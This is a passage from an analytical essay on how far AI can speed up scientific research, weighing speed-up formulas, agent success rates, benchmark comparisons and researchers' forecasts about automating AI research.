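The economists Jones and Tonetti find the same effect in a model of the wider economy, in which automation spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because human labour improves slowly and limits output even after machines have taken over most tasks. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links".

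The result is very sensitive to *p*. If AI makes 95% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project becomes about 17 times faster, and at 99% it becomes about 50 times faster. So both sides can accept the formula and still expect very different speed-ups. Data on how researchers spend their time today can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show how little human work a project could need. A laboratory might replace some experiments with simulations, or choose questions that need less bench work. AI can also create human work. If people must spend five days checking its output in the first example, where the project originally took 100 days, the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.9.

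In support of the premise, Erdil and Barnett note that researchers have already automated much of their programming, first with shared software libraries and then with language models, and science did not suddenly accelerate. This fits the formula, but it is weak evidence about the future. Completely automating even 20% of the work would make the whole only 1.25 times faster, so there was no reason to expect a sudden acceleration from those tools.

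### What researchers report

OpenAI, which builds the models, estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed what they give to agents.

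These rates are high enough to matter but leave a lot for people to do. If a researcher's job consisted only of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. Researchers also chose the tasks, so the figures don't show whether an agent would choose useful ones.

Answers to a hypothetical question in OpenAI's survey suggest a similar gain. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. If output is proportional to staff, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

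Results for particular kinds of work support the crossing view less well. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. Yet noticing that something is wrong is an ability that models supposedly lack, and developers have trained them most in programming. Perhaps most problems in a training run are familiar, and serving code has to meet many unwritten requirements. Either way, "noticing what is odd" seems too broad a category to predict which tasks agents will find difficult.

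*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to ask for a check or a revision, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. All three authors work for OpenAI. Messages to a chatbot also reveal little about work at a laboratory bench.

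The study by Liao and colleagues also complicates the claim that choosing questions is a human job. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one. Once they had a specific question in mind, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining or judging it. AI therefore took part in the choice, but people still decided which proposals to pursue.

If AI speeds up hypothesis generation more than experiments, the fourth premise implies a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The extra hypotheses could still be useful. A scientist who can test ten a year may do better choosing them from a list of 100 than from a list of 20, as long as the longer list contains better ideas and the scientist can recognize them.

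Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to repair and speed up ageing scientific programs. The agents helped, but much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in July that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. If AI's ability varies across research tasks as much as these reports suggest, no such milestone should suddenly put scientists out of work either.

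Models do better at mathematics than at open-ended research, but they are improving at both, as METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations showed. Whether automated science must cross the gap depends more on how good models become at open-ended research than on how much better they are at mathematics.

### Science scores and game scores

If research requires handling unfamiliar environments, models that do better on ARC-AGI-3 should also do better at scientific work. Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on scientific tasks they carry out by typing commands, allows a rough comparison. The table combines OpenAI's results on that benchmark with ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard harness.

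| Model | Release | Terminal-Bench Science | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 64.6% | 62.7% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, and Opus 5 and Astra each get nearly the same score on both. The near-equality is a coincidence, because the tests don't share a scale and a different harness raises Astra's game score to 99.9%. The shared order is also weak evidence that the tests are related, since three models would rank the same way on two unrelated tests one time in six.

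The larger problem is that the models came out one after another, and later models tend to be better at most things. The same three models rank in the same order on the business test AutomationBench and on the programming test DeepSWE, but this doesn't show that updating customer records requires skill at puzzle games. On FrontierMath, however, Sol beats Opus 5.

The three scores fit several explanations equally well. Skill in new environments may help with science. Training agents to act, look at the result and try again may help with both. Or the companies may have trained their models separately for each kind of task. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model on unfamiliar games and another on an equal amount of something else, then compare their scores on science tasks. Outsiders who can't run this experiment could at least add more models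 to the comparison. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 score 21.4% and 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, but OpenAI's table has no ARC-AGI-3 scores for them.

### Can people do the missing parts?

A defender of the bypass view can accept most of this and answer that people will do whatever AI can't. In the Riemann proof, for example, a mathematician chose the approach, and Claude did far more work than any person could have done in the time. If a few hours of human judgment can direct months of machine work in other fields too, then *p* is already close to 1 and the gap matters little.

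This reply limits how much science can speed up. In the first example, where people do everything AI can't, science goes 4.8 times faster. That would be an extraordinary change, but it is far from the explosive growth Karnofsky described, which depended on removing the human limit altogether. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as automated science, since someone satisfied with a fivefold speed-up has little reason to worry about the generality gap.

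The fivefold figure also holds only if people can spend all the time they save on the remaining work, and they may not have the right skills for it. A statistician whose analysis now takes an hour can't necessarily run an electron microscope, so the queue for the microscope gets longer.

Some human work would remain even without a generality gap. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, describes what they want to verify and keep under human control. A scientist who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods and files the agent used and whether others can reproduce the results. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but the scientist would still be responsible for the work. This part of the slowdown comes from how people choose to run science, so it doesn't support the claim that AI has to cross the gap first.

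### Can AI research close the gap?

The more ambitious reply is that AI systems need to automate only AI research, and can then remove their own weaknesses. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, made it in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. The commenter expected the same by the end of 2028, because once AI could do the programming in AI research, advances that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months.

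Patel rejected this in his December essay. He found it very hard to believe that an automated researcher could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have". He also thought the companies' own spending suggested doubt, because they were paying to train models in skills such as making slides, which would be unnecessary if an automated researcher were about to solve learning in general.

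Eleven months later, Patel changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. One reason he gives is how fast AI has improved in fields with checkable answers, and what that implies for AI research.

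In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But he no longer expects this weakness to prevent them from automating AI research, so one of the best-known advocates of the crossing argument now holds the bypass view on that question.

Patel's new position depends on how much of AI research can be checked. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become superhuman at the engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable relative to execution. If closing the gap takes a new idea like Radford's, faster engineering would help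 people test ideas but might not supply the right one. If it takes many small improvements to memory, training data and checking, engineering may be enough. The quick gains on ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers fit the second possibility better, though outsiders don't know what produced them.

Computing power is another possible limit. Erdil and Barnett point out that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and that experiments need chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A standard formula, with research effort *R* and computing power *C* given equal weight, is

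output = (½ *R*^ρ + ½ *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If *C* stays the same while *R* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output levels off at about five times its original level. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so the manufacturing figure shows only that the feedback loop could stall early.

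There are signs that AI research has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models before their later training. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

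The trend alone doesn't show how much of this striking change came from AI doing research and how much from extra computing power or people's ideas. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so the gain may be smaller for other material. And a model can become much better at predicting code without becoming better at learning an unfamiliar job.

Erdil's forecasts have become more dramatic than the 2025 essay might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

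But his median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right about both, models will stop failing at unfamiliar games more than a decade before they can do all of a researcher's job. Crossing the gap these tests measure would then be only an early step towards automated science.
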